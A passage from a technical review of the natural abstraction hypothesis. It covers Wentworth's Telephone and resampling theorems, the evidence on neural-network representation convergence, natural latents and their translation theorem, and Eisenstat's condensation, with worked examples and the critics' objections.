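- As n grows, fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞.

Far along the chain, successive layers give almost the same information about the starting point, M₀. The proof uses the fact that the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each layer loses almost no information about M₀.

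Suppose a message has two equally likely lengths and two equally likely first letters. Every player passes on the length correctly but gets the letter wrong 10% of the time. The letter carries 0.53 bits about the original after one whisper and about 0.008 bits after ten. As the number of whispers grows, this amount approaches zero, and only the information about the length remains.

The theorem only requires conservation to become exact in the limit, although people often summarize it as saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. In an example of Wentworth's, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on. Every cut has an independent random error of, say, 1 mm. No string is an exact copy, but the average length of each generation converges, because each generation has more strings over which the errors can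 cancel. After any number of generations, the average still estimates the original length with a typical error of at most 1 mm.

The theorem does not cover finite distances, where people use most of their concepts. *Natural Abstractions* points out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. If we keep only the information that survives at unlimited distance, we leave out the gear's speed. The theorem also does not show whether information fades smoothly or in separate stages, which might correspond to levels of abstraction.

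The theorem also does not show that the surviving summary is small. If every layer copies an entire library perfectly, all of it survives. Wentworth had described the claim that distant parts of most physical systems interact through small summaries as "basically proven". He agreed that this wording was too strong after Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that no theorem addressed the size of the summary.

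### Redundancy by resampling

The Telephone theorem gives different summaries for different chains of Markov blankets. Wentworth's next definition avoids this by using information that appears in many places. For example, we can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of its metal, but we can't work out the velocity of one atom from a distant patch.

To find the redundant information in variables X₁, …, Xₙ, we repeatedly resample them one at a time, drawing each new value from that variable's probability distribution given all the others. If X⁰ is the original set of values and X^∞ is the result after unlimited resampling, the amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞).

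For example, suppose we toss a fair coin and write down the result. If the record is always right, we can resample the coin from the record and the record from the coin forever without losing the result, so there is 1 bit of redundant information. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each resampling has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and eventually no information about the original toss remains. The redundant information is exactly 0, even though the record still contains 0.53 bits of information about the coin. So the exact definition does not tolerate small errors.

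Wentworth's solution is to consider very large systems, in which the loss can be extremely slow. Suppose we measure a stick 10,000 times with a typical error of 1 mm, then alternately resample the stick's length and all the measurements. The length drifts by about 0.14 mm in 100 rounds and 14 mm in a million. With more measurements, it drifts more slowly. The length therefore survives if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds, but not in the reverse order. Wentworth left this problem for a mathematician to sort out, and by March 2023 none had.

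According to the main theorem about resampling, in a system of infinitely many variables, parts that are far enough apart are independent once we know everything that resampling conserves, whichever chain of blankets we use to define "far". If correct, this improves on the Telephone theorem. But Chan, Lang and Jenner had only a proof sketch to work from and were not sure it could be made rigorous. Wentworth told them that the sketch for another theorem in the same essay was wrong and that the theorem itself might be false.

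Soares spent many hours questioning Wentworth about the main theorem and trying to build small examples of it. The theorem turned out to need infinitely many different variables. Soares also found a case in which the mutual information in a finite system does not approach the infinite system's value as the finite system grows. The theorem therefore does not tell us, even approximately, how a large finite system behaves. Soares considered this flaw fatal to Wentworth's version of the theorem but thought the theorem could probably be repaired.

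Wentworth conceded that finite approximations were the right target and admitted he had underestimated how hard they would be. He defended the loose proofs, arguing that making a formulation rigorous before knowing whether it is the right one wastes effort. That is a reasonable way to do research, but it means the theorem was not yet much evidence for the hypothesis.

The result also depends on which variables we use to describe the system. Suppose the midpoint of two particles is 0.5 to 1.5 metres from a wall, on either side with equal probability, and the particles are at most half a metre apart. Both particles are always on the same side, so resampling their positions one at a time preserves 1 bit of information, the side they are on. If we instead describe them by their midpoint and the gap between them, and these are independent, there is no redundant information.

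Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some descriptions because interactions are local, and that it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant regions. One of the critics answered that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes distant regions. The critic seems right that locality alone does not rule out every troublesome description that scientists find useful.

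### When is a small summary enough?

Even if we know what information is conserved, we might need an enormous amount of data to represent it. Wentworth hoped to solve this problem with a theorem from statistics. If we toss a biased coin 1,000 times, we can learn as much about the bias from the number of heads as from the full sequence of tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

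The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem of the 1930s describes when a summary of fixed size is enough, however much data we collect. It assumes that the data points are independent given an unknown parameter θ, that they all have the same distribution, and that θ does not affect which values are possible. Under some further technical conditions, such a summary exists exactly when the distribution has the form

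P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(U(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ)

where U and g are lists of a fixed number of functions and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Distributions of this form are called exponential families. The summary is the sum of g(x) over the data. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, g(x) is (x, x²), so we need to keep only two totals.

Wentworth's generalized version drops the assumption that the data points have the same distribution. It also replaces full independence with a weaker condition: given θ, each variable depends directly on only a few others. If a sufficient statistic with D numbers exists, then

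P(X | θ) = exp(U(θ) · Σ gᵢ) × h × Π ψⱼ / Z(θ)

Here each gᵢ depends on one variable and its direct causes, and h does not depend on θ. The factors ψⱼ belong to exceptional variables, which may depend on θ in any way. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. With k = 6 and D = 2, there are fewer than 72, a negligible number in a system of a million variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a proof that is complete except for some technical conditions.

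Soares objected that the theorem assumes most of what we wanted to explain. It starts from the existence of a small summary, and the conclusion follows fairly directly. Wentworth had thought it was enough for θ to be small, but a standard example shows why it isn't. A lighthouse at a known distance from a straight shore flashes in random directions, and we record where the flashes hit the shore. The only unknown is the lighthouse's position along the shore. But the recorded points follow a Cauchy distribution, which is not an exponential family, so no summary of fixed size captures all the information they contain about that position.

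Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he had been confusing the two assumptions. He had also hoped to prove that the information conserved by resampling leads to exponential families, but his proof turned out to be wrong, and he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

A forum post, *KPD is a weak obstruction*, argues that the independence assumption is unnecessary. If the order of the data doesn't affect our conclusions, we can replace the data with totals such as Σx, Σx² and Σx³. But with n data points we may need about n totals, which saves no space. The post's simplest remedy is to assume that only the first few totals matter, which again assumes that a small summary exists.

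### Why the theorems do not give us "tree"

The order of the data matters for many ordinary concepts. If we shuffle the pixels in a photograph of a tree, nobody can recognize the tree. The generalized theorem can allow for some of this structure, but it still describes only the form of a summary and doesn't identify any concept in it.

The definitions of redundancy have a similar limitation: they put all the redundant information together. In a forest, that might include facts about trees, soil and weather, and no theorem divides it into separate concepts. Soares considered defining "window" as whatever we could work out about one window from all the others. But this requires already knowing which objects are windows, and Soares was unsure whether the circularity could be removed.

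Mutual information also ignores how hard it is to extract information. An encrypted message can contain all the information in the original but be useless to anyone without the key. Two AI systems could contain the same information in forms that neither could feasibly translate. Wentworth agreed that this was missing and said it had become his main focus. His later work on natural latents deals with translation and allows for approximation. A reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* adds that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning that covers how much data and computation each concept requires.

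Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. His early experiments, which he did not write up, had mixed results. Attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, basically failed, but a local version of the method worked well on a network that generates images. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the lack of major experiments worrying and thought that research on the inner workings of neural networks was already making progress on universality.

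### Do neural networks converge?

That research had produced mixed evidence by 2023. Different image networks often learn similar circuits, and AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed some human chess concepts. But some features appear in one network and not in another. In one study, small networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

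In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as neural networks grow and improve, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. One way to test this is to take 1,001 photographs with captions, find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and find its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, and chance alone would give 1%. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment, compare the pattern of similarities among all the items. Huh and colleagues reported convergence on both kinds of measure.

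Some of this convergence may be an artefact of model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider models get higher scores on the global measures even when their representations are unrelated. Greater depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a good match by luck, and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304. If the scores were independent normal noise, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

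To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which photograph went with which caption and recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. They counted any real score below a threshold set by the shuffled scores as zero. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared. The models' representations still agreed significantly on which items are near each other, but did not show the same agreement on how far apart those neighbours are.

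*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale. Neighbour measures depend on relationships between items, while the global measures that lost their trend also depend on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the global trend, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question. So the evidence supports agreement about neighbours fairly well, but stronger kinds of convergence are in dispute.

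Two minds can agree about neighbours without sharing concepts. Two people might arrange paint samples from green to blue in the same order, so that every sample has the same neighbours, but disagree about where green ends. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that minds will also agree, at least roughly, about such boundaries, and these scores do not test that.

### Are the models just copying us?

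The models might also agree because their training data reflects human choices about what to photograph, write about and mention in captions. A vision model and a language model could both learn human concepts from this material, even if a mind that had never encountered it would divide up the world differently. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to shared training data, scale and training objectives.

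*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. It suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. If people generated most of those observations, that structure includes the ways people tend to describe things.

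Shared data cannot fully explain convergence, since the small networks above learned different representations from identical data. Shi and colleagues also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement independently trained models reliably reach. These results show that shared data does not guarantee convergence, but not that models would converge without it.

The reason for the overlap may not matter much to someone trying to read a current language model's goals, because human concepts are a good place to start either way. It matters more for future systems that learn mainly from their own experience. If current models simply inherited their concepts from us, those systems may develop different ones.

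Comparing models with human brains does not easily separate the two explanations, because people wrote the text that language models learn from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors supposed to make models converge also make them more similar to human brain activity, but inheritance could explain that similarity too. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the test to models that predict how actions change an environment. Such models could provide better evidence if researchers trained them on separate recordings of physical events, without human captions or choices about what to record. If they still developed the same concepts as people, inheritance would be a much less plausible explanation.

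## When must one agent's concepts translate into another's?

Two agents can make identical predictions with completely different concepts, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that an AI contains the human concepts researchers hope to find in it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's. Unlike the theorems about resampling, their theorem tolerates small errors in those conditions.

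### Two agents with the same predictions

Suppose Alice and Bob each predict two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every pair of values, but they use different latent variables to explain why the observations are related.

For example, half the coins in the bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it 11 times in the morning (X₁) and 11 in the afternoon (X₂). Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but Alice thinks in terms of the two types of coin, while Bob thinks in terms of four equally common machines that make the coins, two for each type.

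A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information between the observations that remains once Λ is known.
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

If both errors are small but not zero, Λ is an approximate natural latent. The table gives the errors, in bits, for four possible latents in the coin example.

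| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| Type of coin | 0 | 0.002 |
| Machine that made it | 0 | 1.002 |
| All the morning's tosses | 0 | 5.2 |
| A constant | about 1 | 0 |

Only the type of coin both explains the relationship between the morning and afternoon tosses and can be recovered from them. The identity of the machine that made the coin also explains the relationship, but no number of tosses can distinguish two machines that make the same type of coin. A constant is trivial to recover but doesn't explain the relationship.

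### A mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is about two latents. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′.

To prove the exact version, fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both always equal Λ′. If Λ′ could still take two values, a and b, there would be some chance that f₁(X₁) was a while f₂(X₂) was b, which is impossible because they are always equal. So Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed, which means it is a function of Λ.

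If Λ has mediation error ε_med and Λ′ has redundancy error ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

We can prove this by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ in two:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ)

The first term is at most ε_red, because X₁ almost determines Λ′. The second term is the information X₁ gives about Λ′ once Λ is known. It is at most the information X₁ gives about Λ′ and X₂ together, given Λ, which equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂). Here I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is ε_med, and I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) is at most ε_red because X₂ also almost determines Λ′.

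A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other one. Any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values. If the conditions hold only approximately, knowing one latent leaves little uncertainty about the other.

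### The translation theorem

Now suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

The central theorem gives one direction of the translation. A natural latent is redundant, so if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's latent determines Alice's. In our example, anyone who knows which machine made the coin can work out its type.

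For the other direction, suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are always independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so it must also be a function of X₂. Alice's latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and it satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural. We need this assumption because a constant is a function of every latent Bob could have but generally fails mediation. In the approximate version, the same argument shows that if Alice's uncertainty given Bob's latent is never more than ε, her redundancy error is at most ε.

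This second half depends on letting Bob use concepts that few minds would use, such as memorizing the whole morning to explain the afternoon's tosses. If we considered only agents with compact latents, Alice might get her guarantee with a latent that is not natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this by claiming necessity only "absent further constraints".

The first half matters more for finding human concepts in an AI, and the central theorem assumes less about the human concept than the translation theorem does, because the concept need not be a mediator. If a person can recover a concept from either of two observations, and the AI's latent explains all the dependence between those observations, then the AI's latent determines the concept. But many things people care about don't meet even this weaker condition. For example, two short clips of someone at work may each leave us unsure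 whether that person is happy.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to compute the translation, so it doesn't solve the earlier problem of encrypted information. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### The coin with an unknown bias

The worked example uses a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The question is how well the coin's bias determines the median of the first batch.

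The bias is a perfect mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit.

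The theorem gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so tracking them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem is reasonably tight here.

The median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for too little of the information the two batches share. The batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and about 2.9 bits remain once we know the median. *$500 Bounty Problem* makes the same point about a latent that records only whether the bias is above or below one half.

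The obvious alternative is the bias itself, but we have to round it because specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many bits. Rounding to the nearest tenth gives a redundancy error of about 0.33 bits, because the bias is sometimes close to a rounding boundary, and a mediation error of at least 0.8 bits. Finer rounding would reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) describes the bias of a die, "to reasonable precision", as an approximate natural latent. That is fair if an error of a fraction of a bit is acceptable, but more flips per batch will not make both errors vanish.

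The total number of heads in both batches is not a good substitute for the bias, because it fails both conditions. Knowing the total makes the batches more dependent, since we can subtract the number of heads in the first batch to get the number in the second. The original post on the theory, also called *Natural Latents*, warns that the most subtle mistakes with natural latents involve this kind of unwanted precision.

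### Four kinds of redundancy

So far, redundancy has meant that any one observation determines the latent. Other versions of the theory use weaker conditions. These conditions differ in how many observations we need, and in whether those observations must determine the latent or only carry as much information about it as the full set does.

| | Strong: any one observation is enough | Weak: all but one are enough |
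|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | each observation determines the latent | any set with one left out determines the latent |
| Stochastic | each observation is as informative about the latent as all of them | any set with one left out is as informative as all of them |

Strong and weak redundancy are the same with two observations but very different with many. If we roll a biased die 1,000 times and treat each roll as an observation, any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but a single roll gives very little information about it. The bias is therefore weakly redundant but not strongly redundant. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) recommends grouping the rolls into two or three large batches, each of which is enough for a good estimate.

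Grouping observations also improves the bounds. The proven error bound grows with the number of separate observations, and Wentworth and Lorell call the result for 1,000 individual rolls quite poor. If the rolls are grouped into two batches of 500, the simple bound for two observations applies.

Unlike a deterministic latent, a stochastic latent can include noise unrelated to the data. Suppose Alice's latent is the type of coin plus the result of an unrelated die roll. The tosses give no information about the roll, so a single batch is still as informative about this latent as both batches. The latent therefore satisfies stochastic redundancy about as well as the type alone does. But it fails deterministic redundancy, because the tosses leave log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty about the roll.

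A stochastic natural latent gives a weaker guarantee. Once we know Bob's latent, Alice's adds almost no information about the observations, but we may be unable to compute Alice's latent from Bob's. The guarantee also requires the two latents to be independent given the observations. To see why, suppose Bob's latent includes a random bit, and Alice's latent is 1 if that bit differs from the first toss and 0 if it matches. Alice's latent is trivially redundant because it reveals nothing about the tosses on its own, but combined with Bob's random bit it reveals the first toss.

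The March 2025 version of the paper used stochastic latents with weak redundancy and needed this assumption throughout. The September version uses deterministic latents with strong redundancy and drops the assumption. In the post that accompanied the paper, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they had not wanted to lose generality by switching to deterministic latents. They switched once they thought they had proved that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one, but that proof later failed and had to be replaced.

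### When do natural latents exist?

An exact natural latent exists when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that shared value. For example, if two people each get a copy of the same message and add private notes unrelated to the other's, the message is an exact natural latent.

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) explains why with two measures from the 1970s. Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine. Wyner common information is the least information about X₁ and X₂ that a perfect mediator can carry. The mutual information of X₁ and X₂ is always at least the first measure and at most the second, and an exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

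For the coin toss whose record is wrong 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure is 0, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the Wyner measure is 0.87 bits. Even a little noise separates the three measures. If a record copies a fair coin toss but has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random result, the Gács–Körner measure drops from 1 bit to 0, while the mutual information falls only to about 0.955 bits.

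An approximate natural latent can still exist despite that noise. The toss itself, used as the latent, mediates perfectly and has a redundancy error of about 0.045 bits. But with too little data, there may be no good approximation either. If we toss a coin from our bag only once in the morning and once in the afternoon, the coin's type has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and a constant has a mediation error of 0.32 bits.

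Continuous quantities have a stricter limit. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) studies two observations that are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed, with any relationship between them linear) and have correlation ρ. If a latent has mediation error m, its redundancy error is at least

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + s)), where s satisfies m = −½ log₂(1 − s²)

The post measures stochastic redundancy error, which is never larger than the deterministic error, so the lower bound applies to both. With perfect mediation, s is 0, and the redundancy error is at least 0.46 bits for a correlation of 0.9. Allowing a mediation error of 0.1 bits reduces this minimum to 0.24 bits.

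The penalty for perfect mediation rises as the two observations become more similar. It approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, then drops to zero when the observations are identical. The same half-bit penalty arises with a die of unknown bias. A second run of the same length as the first doubles the data and halves the variance of our estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are.

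The two errors can't both be smaller than about 0.18 bits when ρ is 0.9, or about 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1. This makes the translation bound weak when the observations share little information. At ρ = 0.9 they share 1.2 bits, and the bound on H(Λ′ | Λ) can't be lower than 0.55 bits, just under half of that. At ρ = 0.9999 they share 6.1 bits, and the bound can't be lower than 0.62 bits, about a tenth.

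Our bag of coins does much better because it contains two well-separated types, with no coin near the boundary, so eleven tosses almost always reveal a coin's type. The theory therefore seems best suited to concepts that divide the world into distinct kinds. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* speculates that this is part of why minds use discrete symbols. However, *Introduction* (2026), which opens the same series of posts, concedes that the world is not even approximately Gaussian, so these exact limits may not carry over to ordinary concepts.

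Wentworth and Lorell expect to find approximate natural latents in many physical systems. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are nearly independent once we know it. In another example, part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same for a certain time while the rest becomes random. The stable part is then an approximate natural latent between the start and end of that period. This covers the finite distances and times that the Telephone theorem left out.

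### What if the agents almost agree?

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. A person and an AI will rarely agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that a natural way to relax this requirement fails.

Suppose a cable takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the output is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being right, about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million.

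The message is a natural latent for Alice, while a constant is one for Bob because he has almost no dependence to explain. Both latents have errors of only about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the cable and Bob's contains none. So the KL divergence between two agents' predictions does not usefully bound the difference between their natural latents. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence.

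The counterexample applies to versions of the theorem in which the agents agree only approximately. It does not refute the 2025 theorem, which assumes that the agents agree exactly on X₁ and X₂. When Wentworth and Lorell call their results robust to approximation, they mean robust to errors in mediation and redundancy, not to differences in the agents' predictions.

How worrying the counterexample is remains debatable. A divergence of 50 bits means that a typical observation favours one agent's predictions over the other's by a factor of about a quadrillion, so Alice's and Bob's predictions aren't close in any ordinary sense. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole but notes that the agents could settle such differences by experiment, and here sending one message would be enough. A reader of the original post also asks whether concepts should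 survive a small update, since one decisive experiment can change how scientists think about a whole system. The reader's doubt seems right in this case, but it doesn't give us a theorem for agents whose predictions really are close.

One partial repair is to compare particular latents instead of arbitrary ones. For each agent, we resample every variable once, simultaneously instead of in sequence, and use the results as the latent. A bound added to the tiny-mixtures post in July 2024 limits how much these latents can differ in what they imply about the observations, but it grows with the number of variables, and the post calls it mediocre. Another partial repair, in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the data. It doesn't need matching probabilities, but both agents must describe the same data.

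Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. If Alice compares morning tosses with afternoon tosses and Bob compares tosses of one coin with tosses of another, the theorem doesn't connect their latents. A review of the original *Natural Latents* post points out that the theory doesn't explain how to pick the observations out of a general stream of data. It also notes that an agent with a lot of computing power might replace "tree" with a complete classification of tree types. That classification would still contain the information about "tree", but an auditor might find it hard to extract.

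### Looking for natural latents

The examples above start with a guess, such as the type of coin, and check whether it is natural. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses the same simultaneous resampling to find candidates without guessing. If each observation consists of a shared value plus private noise, resampling keeps the shared value and replaces the noise. For three or more observations, the post proves that if any latent satisfies mediation and strong redundancy with small errors, the resampled variables do too, with errors at most about 16 times as large. So if the resampled variables have large enough errors, no latent satisfies both conditions with small errors.

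The post tests the method on simulated normal data with a known latent.

| Error in bits | Known latent | Resampled variables |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The method finds a latent that does about as well as the known one, without being told what the known one is. But neither latent is a good natural latent in the strong sense, and the theorem implies that no latent in this system has both strong errors below about 0.13 bits. The test also started from a known distribution, whereas an auditor studying a neural network would have to estimate one.

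Progress towards applications has been slow, and the same review of the original post says its authors seem to have had difficulty building any. Related work on real data has come from engineers who want to compress images. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) train a compression program with three channels to separate information that several computer vision tasks share from information specific to each task. They want to avoid storing the shared information twice, and they do not frame their work as a search for natural latents.

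*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* considers two Gaussian observers who can each see many features of an object. Their best shared concept keeps the features on which their views overlap strongly and discards the rest. If the overlap shrinks with distance, the shared concept should lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. The post proposes looking for this pattern in the representations that neural networks learn.

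## Do different definitions of abstraction pick out the same concepts?

A natural latent is a single variable that summarizes what a set of observations has in common, but real data often has several layers of shared structure. Two descriptions of dogs share facts about dogs, and both share more general facts about animals with a description of a cat. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives each layer its own latent variable.

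### How condensation scores a set of concepts

In the review *Condensation* (2025), Demski compares the theory to an information desk. Clerks answer questions from notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Differential equations are useful for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so they belong in a notebook with both tags. If each subject's notebook repeated them, a clerk answering a question about both subjects would fetch the same material twice. If one notebook covered everything, a clerk answering a question about one subject would also have to fetch the material on the other.

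In the mathematical version, the observations X₁, …, Xₙ take the place of the questions. Every non-empty set A of observations has a latent variable Y_A, which contributes to the observations in A and may be constant. The latents that contribute to an observation must together determine it. For any group of observations B, the conditioned score is

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | the latents of all larger sets containing A)

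where the sum covers every A that overlaps B. The score conditions on the latents of larger sets because anyone who fetches Y_A also fetches those. A notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the reader has the one on differential equations.

The score is at least H(X_B), the entropy of the observations in B, because the latents in the sum determine those observations. A condensation is perfect if its score equals H(X_B) for every B.

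Suppose X₁ and X₂ share one random bit, and each also has a private random bit. The table compares three ways to organize the three bits.

| | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the observations | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Score with one shared latent and two private ones | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Score with all three bits in one shared latent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score with no shared latent | 2 | 2 | 4 |

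Only the first arrangement is perfect. The second would also qualify under an ordinary measure of compression, because it stores all the data in three bits.

### When is a perfect condensation possible?

Let Y(B) be all the latents that contribute to anything in B. The excess in the score has two parts:

score(B) − H(X_B) = [score(B) − H(Y(B))] + H(Y(B) | X_B)

The first part measures dependence among the latents that the latents of larger sets do not explain. The second is the uncertainty about the latents that remains after we see the observations in B. Neither can be negative, so a perfect condensation needs both to be zero for every B. Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 expresses this as two conditions:

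- Each observation determines every latent that contributes to it, so H(Y_A | Xᵢ) = 0 whenever Xᵢ is in A.
- Given the latents of all larger sets containing A, Y_A is independent of all other latents except those of A's own subsets.

These conditions resemble redundancy and mediation. As with natural latents, real data usually meets them only approximately. In our bag of coins, we can use the type of coin as the shared latent and the tosses as the private ones. The excess for one observation is then the redundancy error we found earlier, which is 0.47 bits for a single toss and 0.002 bits for a batch of 11.

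Demski notes that some data has no good condensation. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these three variables are independent, so the only latents that two of them can each determine on their own are constants. With only private latents, the score for all three variables is 3 bits, although their joint entropy is 2 bits. Putting the information in a shared latent removes this excess but makes the score for a single variable too high.

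Another version of the theory uses message lengths instead of probabilities. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) points out that in this version, writing down one coin toss takes a whole bit, however biased the coin is. A latent for the bias therefore doesn't shorten the messages unless we first group the tosses.

### When do two condensations agree?

Suppose Alice has a perfect condensation Y and Bob has a perfect condensation Z of the same observations. Let Y↑A stand for Y_A together with the latents of all larger sets containing A. The agreement theorem (5.15) is that, for every A,

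H(Y↑A | Z↑A) = H(Z↑A | Y↑A) = 0

Y↑A and Z↑A determine each other. Suppose A contains X₁, X₂ and X₃. Each of these observations determines Y↑A on its own. Bob's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, so they also determine Y↑A, and so do his latents that contribute to X₂. These two collections are independent given the latents they have in common. The common latents determine Y↑A by themselves, by the same reasoning that shows a mediator determines anything redundant. Repeating the step with X₃ leaves only the latents that contribute to all three observations, which are Z↑A.

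The theorem does not guarantee that individual latents match. In our three-bit example, Alice might use the private bit of X₁ as her latent for X₁, while Bob uses a bit that records whether that private bit equals the shared one. Both condensations are perfect, but these two latents are independent. Alice and Bob can translate between them only if they also know the shared bit. An auditor who found Bob's latent inside a network might therefore fail to recognize it without also knowing the latents above it.

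Theorem 6.8 is the approximate version, and its proof adds up the errors from similar steps. We choose groups of observations B₁, …, B_k, each of which should nearly determine Alice's concept. Let Z_F be those of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one observation in every group. In outline, the bound is

H(Y↑A | Z_F) ≤ Σ H(Y↑A | X_Bⱼ) + M

where the sum covers the k groups, and M adds up the dependence among Bob's latents that the ones they have in common do not explain. In the bag of coins, two groups of 11 tosses give a bound of about 0.004 bits plus M. Two groups of one toss each give 0.94 bits plus M, which is almost useless for a concept that contains only one bit. But larger groups also let more of Bob's latents into Z_F, so the theorem matches Alice's concept to a less specific part of Bob's model.

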